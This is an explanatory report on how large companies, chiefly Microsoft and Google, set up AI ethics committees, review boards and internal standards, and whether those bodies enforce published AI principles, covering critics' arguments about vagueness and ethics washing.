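# Internal AI oversight bodies in large companies: advisory committees, review boards and the enforcement of AI principles

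## What internal AI oversight bodies are

Internal AI oversight bodies are the committees, offices and boards that a company sets up to check its AI products, research and contracts against values it has publicly announced. Microsoft, Google and SAP have all created such bodies. Some consist of employees who also have another job, others are permanent departments, and a few include academics or other outside experts. Their powers range from writing a memo to a manager to keeping a product off the market. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers all of these groups because it does not specify what powers a board must have.

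### Corporate AI principles, 2016 to 2019

Most of these bodies developed while many companies were publishing AI principles, which are short public statements of the values a company's AI should respect, such as fairness or accountability. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered an early set in a June 2016 magazine essay, which ASU News' *In the news* (2016) described as a framework for relationships between humans and AI. According to Digital Trends, Nadella wrote that AI must assist humanity, be transparent, and raise efficiency without destroying people's dignity. Microsoft later settled on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

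Google published its principles two years after Nadella's essay, under pressure from its own staff. It was working with the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees petitioned against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. The employees' letter asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against building warfare technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*. In June Google said it would let the Maven contract lapse. It also published seven objectives for AI and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance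 that violates international norms. Google called the objectives "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The employees had asked for enforcement, but Google did not say in the announcement who would decide whether a project was prohibited. It removed the list of prohibited applications in February 2025.

By 2019, sets of AI principles were common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 sets of principles or guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had written 19, slightly more than government agencies. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them, and organisations often meant different things by the same word. To make AI more transparent, for example, data protection offices and non-profit groups mainly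 proposed audits, while companies tended to favour technical solutions.

Companies' motives for publishing AI principles are hard to establish. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 documents and proposed six motives. An organisation may want to do good, gain a competitive advantage, plan changes to its own work, influence the world around it (for instance, by adopting a voluntary code to head off a stricter law), look responsible, or look like a leader. One document can serve several of these purposes, and Schiff and colleagues had no systematic way to tell which ones an organisation had in mind. Companies' motives for creating the committees that followed are also uncertain, since a company can set one up to carry out its principles or to improve its reputation.

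Companies also created these bodies because they needed people to write rules and to judge the cases that the rules did not settle. Google's principles included a promise to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", which gave engineers no figure to test against. Google also said that it would go ahead with technology that carried a material risk of harm only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which someone had to judge. Microsoft's product teams likewise "needed concrete and actionable guidance as to what our principles meant", according to the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook (Microsoft, 2022). More recently, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that many companies publish AI strategies, but that it is less clear how they put them into practice. Jeffrey Saviano, a senior lecturer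 quoted in MIT Sloan's *AI ethics and governance*, estimated in 2026 that ethics and governance lag the adoption of AI by at least a couple of years.

### Principles, standards, reviews and gates

Companies use oversight terms loosely. In this report, a *standard* is an internal rulebook that turns principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft's standard, according to the blog post that introduced it (Microsoft, 2022), divides a broad principle such as accountability into goals, such as impact assessment or human oversight, and each goal into requirements, which are steps that a team must take.

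Companies use the word *policy* for anything from a page on a website to a rule that people can be dismissed for breaking. An *enforced policy* is, more narrowly, a specific internal requirement with a named owner, evidence of compliance, monitoring, and a consequence for breach. Some requirements in a standard may meet this definition while others do not.

A *review* is an examination of one product, release or contract against the company's principles or standard. Managers may reject the reviewers' recommendations if the review is advisory, but if it is binding, the product cannot go ahead without the reviewers' approval. Binding reviews depend on a *release gate*, a point in the company's process where work stops until someone has recorded a required approval. Work can be stopped even before development. Under Microsoft's 2022 standard, teams had to write an impact assessment, an account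 of how a system might affect people and society, and get all required approvals of it before development started. They had to review the assessment again before each new release stage.

An *override* is a decision by a more senior person or body to proceed despite the result of a review. Even a binding system may allow one. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a contract under which a company's directors can overrule an ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did.

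### Five kinds of body

The names of oversight bodies are a poor guide to what they do, so it is more useful to look at what each body receives and produces. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) assigns writing principles, reviewing projects, overseeing policy and investigating complaints all to "AI ethics boards or committees", although large companies often divide these tasks. Microsoft's president and chief technology officer lead its Responsible AI Council, although the name suggests a panel of outside advisers.

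| Kind of body | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee of experts | Open questions about new technology, and hard cases from managers or engineers | Recommendations that managers may decline |
| Permanent office that writes rules | Principles, new laws, lessons from earlier cases | Standards, templates, training and review procedures |
| Review board for single cases | A file on one product, release or contract | Approval, refusal or conditions for that case |
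| Council of outside members | Briefings from the company | Opinions, sometimes in a published report |
| Committee of the board of directors | Regular reports from management about risk | Questions and instructions for senior executives |

The best-known advisory committee is Aether, which Microsoft founded in 2016. Schuett and colleagues say it has 20 members. An advisory committee is most useful where no rule exists yet, because its members can study a question for weeks without having to decide a particular case.

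Microsoft added a permanent office, the Office of Responsible AI, in 2019. By then Google had a comparable team. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes it as a mix of social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and technical experts, some of them part-time. The team developed standards and established precedents, so that a decision about one product could guide the next.

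Google drew on senior experts from across its parent company, Alphabet, to review individual cases. These experts had authority over launches, and Google sent the hardest questions to executives. One review concerned a research paper on a speech system that could adapt to new settings with much less data than before. The reviewers considered whether publishing it might help people imitate voices to deceive others. They concluded that the method had limited potential for misuse, partly because ordinary internet recordings would not be good enough to train it. Google approved the paper but decided not to release the models or the code for building speech models from arbitrary recordings. Such reviews have become routine at Microsoft, whose *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft defines a Sensitive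 Use as one that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Over the same period, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release.

Councils of outside members have less time and information than internal committees. Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, had an 11-member ethics board that held two official meetings a year. Each member received $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting attended. Google planned four meetings a year for the outside council it announced in 2019, but closed it about a week later. SAP, the German software company, has paired an outside panel with an internal committee. *SCOR* (2025) presents such outsiders as a guard against a company "marking its own homework". That is a reasonable hope, but Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board has to rely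 on public information and whatever the company decides to share. Meta's Oversight Board is unusual because its decisions bind the company, but they concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI products.

A board of directors has more authority than any other internal oversight body. It sets the company's priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives, and it may delegate some of this work to a risk committee. But many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. They may also become involved only late in a decision. Under the Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision with the directors and a separate oversight trust before proceeding.

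### A hiring tool as an example

Suppose a software company builds a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for its customers' recruiters. The company has published a principle of fairness and has all five kinds of oversight body.

Early on, the head of the product asks the advisory committee whether the company should be in this business. After two months, the committee recommends that the program rank candidates but never reject anyone automatically. The product head accepts the first half of the advice and ignores the second because customers want automatic rejection, and she breaks no rule by doing so.

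The rule-writing office sets a requirement for every product that affects access to jobs, credit or housing, and does not examine this program individually. The requirement has two steps: the team must set a maximum difference in selection rates between groups, then measure the actual difference. Microsoft's 2022 standard has a similar requirement. In this example, the team chooses a limit of five percentage points. In testing, the program recommends 30 of every 100 men for interview and 21 of every 100 women, a gap of nine points. Under Microsoft's standard, the team would have to reassess the design to shrink the gap, document any factors that justify the remaining difference, and publish that difference for customers. That part of the standard does not tell the team to withhold the product. If the redesign reduces the gap to six points, someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

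In this company, the review board decides. Microsoft would also send such a program to individual review. *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of Aether's co-founder Eric Horvitz, lists influence on a person's access to employment among the company's criteria for Sensitive Uses. The invented company's board reads the impact assessment, the test results and the list of intended customers. It approves the ranking function on condition that the team repeats the test after six months, but it refuses to allow automatic rejection. If there is a release gate, the refused feature stays out of the product. If the head of sales can order the launch anyway, that is an override, and it then matters a great deal whether he must give his reasons in writing and who can read them.

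The outside council hears about the program at its spring meeting, three weeks after the first customer signed. One member, who studies disability discrimination, asks how the program treats candidates who stopped working because of illness. Nobody has tested this. The council includes her objection in its annual report. The company can ignore the report, but it risks bad publicity or a resignation if it does.

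The program appears as one line in a quarterly risk report to the directors' committee. The directors do not look at selection rates, but they can ask the chief executive how many products went on sale against the review board's decision and insist on a better answer next quarter.

### When a body makes a difference

The invented company has a full set of oversight bodies, but automatic rejection may still reach its customers. Critics of corporate AI ethics argue more generally that principles mean little until they become monitored and enforced policy. An oversight body has had an effect if a product, release or contract turned out differently because of it. That is difficult to observe from outside, and a review can also repeat work that lawyers and testers have already done. Schuett and colleagues believe that most ethics boards "support, complement, or duplicate existing efforts", though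 they think the additional safety net is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

Counts of reviews, such as Microsoft's 450, show how busy the reviewers are, but judging their influence requires knowing how many proposals they refused or altered. *Aether Committee* reports that Sensitive Use reviews led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others, although this is the account of someone who helped found the process. Google's speech paper is more specific because the company named what it would hold back. But Google chose that case and two others from the hundreds of projects it had reviewed in a year, so they cannot show how often a review changed the outcome.

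## Turning a principle into a rule that can be enforced

Academics and campaigners made most of the case against corporate AI principles in 2018 and 2019, while companies were still announcing them. According to The Intercept (2019), Microsoft published its principles in January 2018. Over the next fifteen months, Facebook, Google, IBM and Amazon announced commitments, bias-testing tools or research grants. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. The critics doubted that any of this would change what companies built or sold. They argued that principles are vague, nobody in particular is responsible for carrying them out, outsiders cannot check whether a company follows them, and a company loses nothing by breaking them.

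### The critics' argument

The fullest version of the argument compares AI with medicine. Many sets of AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned that this resemblance should not reassure us, because medical principles have support that AI developers largely lack. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to serve it. They can draw on long-established norms of good practice. Ethics committees and professional boards turn principles into daily routines. Patients can sue negligent doctors, who may also lose the right to practise.

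Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several defensible meanings, and people choose among them according to their politics and philosophy. A company can therefore promise fairness without committing to any one meaning. The choice matters in court software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One definition of fairness, called calibration, requires that defendants with similar risk scores reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Another requires equal error rates, so that the software wrongly labels the same share of people in each group who would not reoffend as likely to do so. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) point out in *AI Now Report 2018* that software can satisfy both kinds of definition only in highly constrained cases.

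A principle of fairness can support opposite decisions about the same product. Suppose a vendor sells software that predicts whether people will reoffend. In this invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software labels 80 people in group A and 20 in group B as high risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 10% of those labelled low risk, so each label means the same thing in both groups. But among the people who never reoffend, 32 of 50 in group A (64%) were labelled high risk, compared with 8 of 80 in group B (10%). The vendor could cite fairness to defend the product, because the labels mean the same thing for everyone, or to withdraw it, because people in group A who never reoffend are much more likely to be labelled high risk.

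Wide agreement on the principle does not help the vendor choose. Mittelstadt argues that each step, from principle to working norm and from norm to design requirement, needs its own justification. In practice, developers make these choices as they see fit.

Large teams, often in several countries, design, train and configure an AI system, so a fault can rarely be traced to one person or decision. Those teams have no professional duty to put the interests of the people affected ahead of their employer's. In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues, two of whom also worked at Google and Microsoft, complained that the public could not tell who would oversee Google's new principles. Google answered part of that criticism the same month, when it described its review team and the executives who handled the hardest cases.

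Outsiders can compare a company's decision with its principles afterwards, but they cannot see how the company reached the decision and have no power to reverse it. Whittaker and colleagues give the example of Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was quietly developing for China. Google had promised not to pursue technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of human rights, and human rights organisations condemned Dragonfly as a breach of that promise. Google's chief executive defended the project as "exploratory". Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) said that protests by employees and criticism from human rights groups had apparently deterred its development. The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) argued more broadly that the pressure to set limits on AI had come mainly from community groups, workers,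 journalists and researchers, not from corporate ethics statements.

A company also risks little by breaking a principle. It can improve its reputation at once by signing a code without enforceable obligations and, in Mittelstadt's view, gives up nothing by doing so. Its engineers need no licence in most countries, and the IEEE and the ACM, two of the largest professional associations in computing, can at most expel a member, who can keep working. Keeping to a principle takes time and money, for instance to consult the people a product will affect, and investors may not welcome the expense. Whittaker and colleagues report that Facebook's and Twitter's share prices dropped sharply, if briefly, after the companies announced efforts against misinformation and more spending on security and privacy.

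Research on older codes of ethics supports part of this argument. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. In a separate experiment, researchers told software engineers to consider the ACM's code of ethics when making decisions, and observed no difference from a control group. Accounts of engineering scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, seemed more likely to make engineers reflect. These studies concern the effect of codes on individuals. A company's principles can also work through its procedures, by determining which tests a product must pass, but the experiment did not examine that.

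The comparison with medicine is also limited because a software company does not need a licensing board to enforce its own rules. It employs the engineers, decides whom to promote and controls what goes on sale, so if breaking its principles has no consequences, that is partly its own choice. The obvious weakness of internal enforcement is that the managers who would punish a breach may also have profited from it.

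### Ethics washing

Some critics go further and argue that weak principles suit the companies that write them. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes *ethics washing* as the use of ethical language to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. On this view, vague principles help a company by drawing public attention to individual engineers and technical problems such as biased algorithms, and away from its power and profits. Ben Wagner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, has described ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option for those who cannot or will not regulate. Whittaker and colleagues quote him to support their warning that trusting companies to regulate themselves may displace or delay binding law.

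Critics have also targeted groups outside companies. *Governance with teeth*, by the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, recounts how critics accused the European Commission's expert group of ethics washing and of giving too much weight to industry's interests.

Ethics washing is an accusation about motives, which outsiders can seldom prove. They can more easily find out whether a company has ever given anything up to follow a principle. Amnesty International, which was otherwise sceptical of corporate AI ethics, made an exception for Microsoft's decision to turn down facial recognition contracts with two potential clients over human rights concerns. Lost sales like these suggest that a company's stated values affected a decision, but they do not prove good faith, since the company could still use its principles to argue against a new law.

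Critics can also go too far and dismiss ethics altogether because companies misuse it. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, Elettra Bietti looks for a middle ground between this "ethics bashing" and ethics washing. Replacing a vague principle with a better rule still requires an ethical judgment about what makes the rule better.

### Principles where no rule exists

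Defenders of principles can reply that principles guide judgement before a rule exists. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI set up a programme for this purpose in 2025. Its staff examine capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as remembering earlier conversations or operating a computer on a user's behalf. They give product teams early guidance based on the company's AI principles, and Microsoft can later turn that guidance into requirements.

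Engineers face smaller versions of the same problem. While testing MAI-Image-1, a model that generates pictures from text, a Microsoft team noticed that some requests, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", could produce pictures of children whom the user had not explicitly asked for. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. A general concern for children's safety was enough to identify the problem, although nobody could have listed the trampoline request in a rule beforehand.

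Several of the critics accept some version of this reply. Mittelstadt grants that, at best, vague concepts let people adapt requirements to the context. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges the complaint that principles are vague, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits while the industry lacks formal standards. Before the company released a system, auditors would ask how it could fail to meet each principle. Whittaker and colleagues add that principles give employees a shared vocabulary and everyone a statement to judge the company against later. Dragonfly's opponents used Google's principles this way.

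The reply is strongest for new questions and weakens as a company gains experience. A company that still relies on judgement alone after fifty similar cases risks deciding the next one differently for no good reason. In medicine, clinicians have long followed institutional policies and precedents based on principles, and rarely appeal to the principles directly. The reply also assumes that someone is using the principles to make a judgement, which may not happen if a product team can release a system without consulting them.

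### What the critics ask for

Critics' demands overlap, though no single list covers them all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Best Practices* (2019) asks companies to identify the person or office responsible for an AI system and the scope of their accountability, from the whole project down to individual features. Amnesty International wants oversight groups to have a clear remit, and ARTICLE 19 objects that both ethical and technical approaches lack definitions and means of enforcement. Mittelstadt calls for clear review procedures, documentation of models and datasets, and independent audits. Most of these demands concern one of the five elements of an enforced policy:

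- A specific requirement, which two people could read and agree whether a team has met it.
- A named owner, who has to answer when the team has not.
- Evidence, such as test results, so that compliance does not depend on anyone's word.
- Monitoring after release, because a system that passed its tests in March may fail them in October with different users.
- A consequence for breach, such as a delayed launch or a penalty for the manager responsible.

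A company could adopt all five and still keep full control of enforcement, so some critics ask for more. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. Whittaker and colleagues want ordinary employees to have seats on the board of directors and outside experts to audit important systems and publish their findings. They also want companies to protect staff who refuse work on ethical grounds or report their concerns.

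### Fairness in Microsoft's 2022 Standard

Microsoft created its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and publicly released the second version in 2022. It shows in unusual detail how a company turns principles into requirements. The second version has 17 goals: five for accountability, three each for transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two for privacy and security, and one for inclusiveness. The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness are one line each and refer teams to separate company rules, so readers cannot judge those parts from the Standard alone.

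Microsoft's fairness principle is that AI systems should treat all people fairly. Goal F1 narrows this to quality of service, which should be similar for different demographic groups, including marginalised ones. It applies where a system might serve some groups worse than others and Microsoft could remedy this by building the system differently. The team behind a hypothetical dictation program would work through F1's nine requirements as follows.

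1. The team identifies groups that may get worse service, including combinations such as older women with a regional accent, and lists them in the impact assessment.
2. It checks whether its data include enough speakers from each group, collects more where there are gaps, and documents the results.
3. It plans a test and chooses a measure, here the share of words that the program transcribes correctly.
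4. It sets release criteria. In this example, the program must get at least 88% of words right for every group, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups must be no more than four percentage points.
5. It runs the test. The program gets 94% right for the best-served group and 86% for the worst-served, and so misses both targets.
6. It reconsiders the design, including the training data, and consults a company lawyer about any trade-offs. After retraining, the worst-served group's score rises to 89%, which meets the minimum but leaves a gap of five points.
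7. It documents any factors that might justify the remaining gap, such as background noise in the recordings.
8. It records the results from before release and decides how often to repeat the test.
9. It tells customers which groups may get service below the minimum, which gaps may exceed the maximum, and what accounts for them.

F1 then allows the program to go on sale with its five-point gap. As with the hiring tool, the team does not have to reach its own target. Other parts of the Standard are somewhat stricter. A team that misses its release criteria for human oversight must consult its reviewers and draw up a plan to manage the shortfall. If evidence shows that a system does not work for an intended use, the team's options include discontinuing the system.

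The table compares the Microsoft text with the five elements, taking F1 together with the general requirements that apply to every system.

| Element | What the 2022 text supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Specific requirement | Nine steps, including targets for performance and for gaps between groups | The figures, which each team sets for itself |
| Named owner | A list, in the impact assessment, of the people responsible for managing and overseeing the system | A person answerable for fairness in particular |
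| Evidence | Written records of groups, data, tests and results, and some information for customers | A duty to show the full records to anyone outside the company |
| Monitoring | Repeated tests, and a plan drawn up with reviewers if the system later falls below target | A fixed interval between tests, and an independent check of the results |
| Consequence | Redesign, and disclosure of remaining gaps | A bar on release after a missed target, and a penalty for a team that skips a step |

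Evidence is the strongest of the five. The requirement itself is less demanding than its nine steps make it look. The dictation team could have set a minimum of 85% and a maximum gap of ten points, and passed at the first attempt, because F1 does not require anyone outside the team to approve the figures. Microsoft could hardly set one number for every product, since an error rate that is tolerable in dictation might be dangerous in a medical device. But it could make teams justify their figures to a reviewer before testing begins.

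The missing penalty is harder to assess, because Microsoft may discipline employees under other company rules. Its business conduct training also covers responsible AI, and 99% of employees have completed the latest edition. The Standard requires teams to escalate unresolved problems to the Office of Responsible AI, but its public text sets no penalty for the people responsible for a breach. This gap matters most because the meta-analysis found that codes worked only when they were actively enforced.

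The Standard also has more exact requirements for some harms than for others. Teams must set numerical targets for differences in quality of service and in how a system allocates jobs, loans or housing. For stereotyping and demeaning outputs, they need only make a plan, test the system, try to reduce the risk and inform customers. Microsoft explains in a note that methods for reducing this kind of harm are less advanced.

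A system can meet a well-measured target and still be used unfairly. Whittaker and colleagues imagine a facial recognition system that works equally well on light and dark skin but is used disproportionately on people of colour and low-income communities. Such a system could meet every target under F1. Microsoft has to address objections to the use itself through its list of Restricted Uses and its reviews of Sensitive Uses.

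### The Standard since 2022

The dictation program is easy to test because it has one use and a known kind of user. Generative AI fits the 2022 approach less well, because the same system can have many uses and may combine several models with outside tools. Microsoft formalised requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued further guidance on systems that handle several kinds of media, keep long-term memories, operate computers or carry out tasks with little supervision.

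Microsoft then redesigned the whole Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the company needed to adapt more easily to new technology, uses, risks and regulation. The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for individual customers, and has separate requirements for models, platforms on which customers build their own systems, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which has no equivalent in earlier versions, covers other companies' AI applications when Microsoft gives them to its employees or offers them to the public on its websites and in its products.

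The requirements now come in two types. Core requirements always apply to a given kind of technology. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its capabilities and uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a system acts with some autonomy or a model is among the most capable. Microsoft can change a scenario requirement without rewriting the rest. It can also use scenario requirements to keep the Standard in line with separate policies such as the Frontier Governance Framework, its safety framework for advanced models, first published in February 2025.

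Microsoft employees answer a short set of factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. This spares a small team from reading rules meant for a frontier model. However, a wrong answer could lead to a risky product being given light requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the process.

The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, covers AI systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them from one session to the next. If the dictation program became a talking companion of this kind, its team would have to use techniques to prevent it from behaving as if it were human, and set boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young users would need stronger safeguards. For its consumer products, Microsoft lists age-based access limits, parental controls, and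 special responses when a user expresses thoughts of suicide.

Here the rule is vague too. A tester can count wrongly transcribed words, but it is much less clear how to count cases of emotional entanglement, or how many are too many. Microsoft is still discussing with academics, other companies and civil society groups how to define such psychological and social risks and how to measure whether safeguards reduce them. Until they settle on a measure, two reviewers could read the same conversation logs and disagree about whether a product complies.

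The Deployer Chapter is clearer about what teams must document and when they cannot use an application. A team that wants to use another company's application must assess how likely and how serious the risks are, add safeguards where needed, and document the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. It cannot use an application that falls into a restricted category. Teams also enter the application's intended uses and known limits in an internal register. An investigator can later examine these records if the company allows it.

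Outsiders know less about the new Standard than about the old one, because Microsoft's announcement and the development and deployment chapters of its transparency report summarise it without setting out the individual requirements. It is unclear whether the company has published the full text anywhere. The summaries are not detailed enough to repeat the comparison with the five elements line by line, but they do include one promising example. The teams responsible for Ask Microsoft, an AI agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, run automated tests of its safety and of whether its answers rest on reliable sources, and halt deployment if the results fall short. F1 had no such stopping rule in 2022. However, Microsoft presents this as the practice of one product's teams, and it is unclear from the summaries whether the new Standard requires it of others.

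## Microsoft's committees and offices, and who answers to whom

The Responsible AI Standard sets rules for Microsoft's product teams. Other employees write it, check whether teams have followed it, and settle the questions it leaves open. Microsoft has reorganised these employees at least twice since 2016, and its older descriptions of the arrangement are still online, often undated. For example, an undated Microsoft training page lists three central bodies: the Senior Leadership Team, the Office of Responsible AI and Aether. The page must date from 2020 or later, because it also describes a network of "champions" that Microsoft started that year. But it leaves out the Responsible AI Council, which existed by May 2023.

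### Aether before 2019

Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016, and Horvitz became its chair. The name originally stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". In March of that year, Microsoft had released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within days users got it to repeat hateful statements. An IT Pro article from about 2020, *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, calls the episode a wake-up call for a company with few internal processes for governing AI. Microsoft's own accounts of Aether do not mention Tay.

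Aether's members were employees from research, engineering, sales, law and policy, including one from the Office of the Chief Economist. Working groups led by subject experts did most of the detailed work. By 2020 there were six groups, according to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*. They covered sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explanations of AI decisions, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. The groups also produced software, such as Fairlearn, which helps developers assess bias, and InterpretML, which helps them explain a model's predictions.

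Until 2019 Aether also reviewed individual cases. Its Sensitive Uses group, which proposed the criteria for these cases in 2017, took new or difficult ones to the main committee. The committee consulted the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, about questions it could not settle. According to *Aether Committee*, the executives often received several options, with the trade-offs of each. This is a sensible way to inform a decision, but it makes the committee's influence hard to measure, because an executive who picks the riskiest option has not overruled the committee.

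### The Office of Responsible AI and the split of 2019

Aether could recommend company-wide rules but not make them. IT Pro reported that this limitation soon became clear and led Microsoft to create the Office of Responsible AI. The article dates the Office to 2018, but Microsoft dates it to 2019. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, has led the Office since July 2019. She described it as the "governance complement" to Aether's advisory work.

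The Office took over the Sensitive Uses programme and wrote the Responsible AI Standard with help from Aether's experts. In 2020 Microsoft gave it four functions:

- Internal policy, which means setting company-wide rules and deciding who is responsible for what.
- Enablement, or preparing employees, customers and partners to follow responsible AI practices.
- Case management, meaning the review of Sensitive Uses.
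- Public policy, which means helping to shape laws and standards outside the company.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains how the Office makes policy. Its staff first decide where a new policy is needed, based on new laws, product plans, earlier reviews, security tests and incidents. They then consult researchers, engineers and lawyers as they develop it. Meanwhile, a separate engineering team builds tools and writes technical instructions. Product engineers see the policy before it takes effect, so they know what to expect.

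Microsoft's preparations for the EU AI Act show why a permanent organisation is useful. Before the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions about their existing systems, and experts followed up on unclear answers. It also added restricted uses to its internal rules and changed its customer contracts. An advisory committee could have recommended these steps, but someone else would have had to make the teams respond.

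The number of cases was another reason to give reviews to permanent staff. The Sensitive Uses team has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, with nearly two every working day in the latest year. A committee drawn from across the company could not discuss that many cases in depth. A permanent team can also keep records of earlier decisions and apply them to later cases.

The split also had drawbacks. Before 2019, Aether ran the reviews but could not make company-wide rules. The Office now does both, although its reviewers come from several fields and can consult Aether. Reviewers who notice a badly written rule may be colleagues of the people who wrote it, so they can fix it quickly but may be reluctant to admit that it is wrong.

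Combining internal rule-making and public policy work in one office creates a similar tension. Lawmakers can benefit from the advice of people who have applied AI rules in practice, but an office that helps shape legislation also has a reason to prefer laws its company already satisfies.

### Aether's studies of new technology

After the split, Aether focused on advising senior executives, the Office and engineering teams about new technology. Its most substantial method was the *Laser study*, in which experts from several teams spent weeks or months examining one potentially disruptive technology. They looked for harmful behaviour, recommended safeguards and further research, and gave their results to senior leadership.

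Two of these studies examined early versions of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that Microsoft sells access to through its cloud service. Aether's experts advised both product teams months before general release, when design changes were still relatively easy, which is a good use of an advisory committee. But *Aether Committee*, which appears on the website of the committee's own chair, calls the studies "influential" without listing which recommendations the teams accepted.

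Aether's influence is easier to see in its project on media provenance, meaning ways to prove where a photograph or video came from. Aether started the project in 2019 to counter abusive AI-generated media. It led to Project Origin, which Microsoft founded with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*, and later to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition has over 100 member companies and publishes a technical standard. Anyone can examine this result of Aether's work, unlike the results of confidential advice to a product team.

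### The structure in 2026

The table shows the main bodies as Microsoft has most recently described them. Some details come from older accounts, which the text below dates.

| Body | Members | Task | Known powers | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Members of Microsoft's board of directors | Follows progress on responsible AI and connects it to strategy and risk | Gives guidance to management | The full board |
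| Responsible AI Council | Brad Smith, Kevin Scott and corporate vice presidents | Oversees the company-wide programme | Sets direction, with no published power over single releases | The chief executive, through Smith and Scott |
| Office of Responsible AI | Permanent policy, legal and governance staff under Natasha Crampton | Writes rules and runs reviews of Sensitive Uses | Sets requirements for the whole company | Brad Smith, as of 2023 |
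| Corporate vice presidents and division leads | Senior managers within each division | Put the rules into practice in their division | Direct their own staff | Their division's executives |
| Champions | Employees in product groups | Advise teams and, in some units, review impact assessments | Mostly advice | Their own managers |
| Aether | Experts from research, engineering, law and policy | Studies new technology | Advice only | Senior leadership, in its last known form |

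Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the creation of the Responsible AI Council. Crampton's blog post *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) gives an early account of its membership. Smith and the chief technology officer, Scott, chaired the Council. The other members were senior business managers responsible for carrying out the rules and representatives of research, policy and engineering teams, including Aether, which gave advice, and the Office, which wrote the rules.

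According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, Smith and Scott still lead the Council, but its members are now corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and business functions. Microsoft no longer mentions representatives of Aether or the Office. They may still attend, but Microsoft publishes no membership list or minutes that would confirm it. If they have lost their seats, the Council is now more clearly a meeting of managers, who can make their divisions act but may have less reason to question a launch.

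The Council holds oversight meetings every quarter, which limits what it can examine. Microsoft's reviews of generative AI features and products in the year to June 2026 averaged more than 600 per meeting. The Council could discuss trends, new policies and a few disputed cases, but most release decisions must be made elsewhere. According to the older training page, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases. Microsoft does not repeat this in the 2026 report, so it is unclear whether that team, the Council or somebody else now makes the final decision.

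#### Vice presidents, division leads and champions

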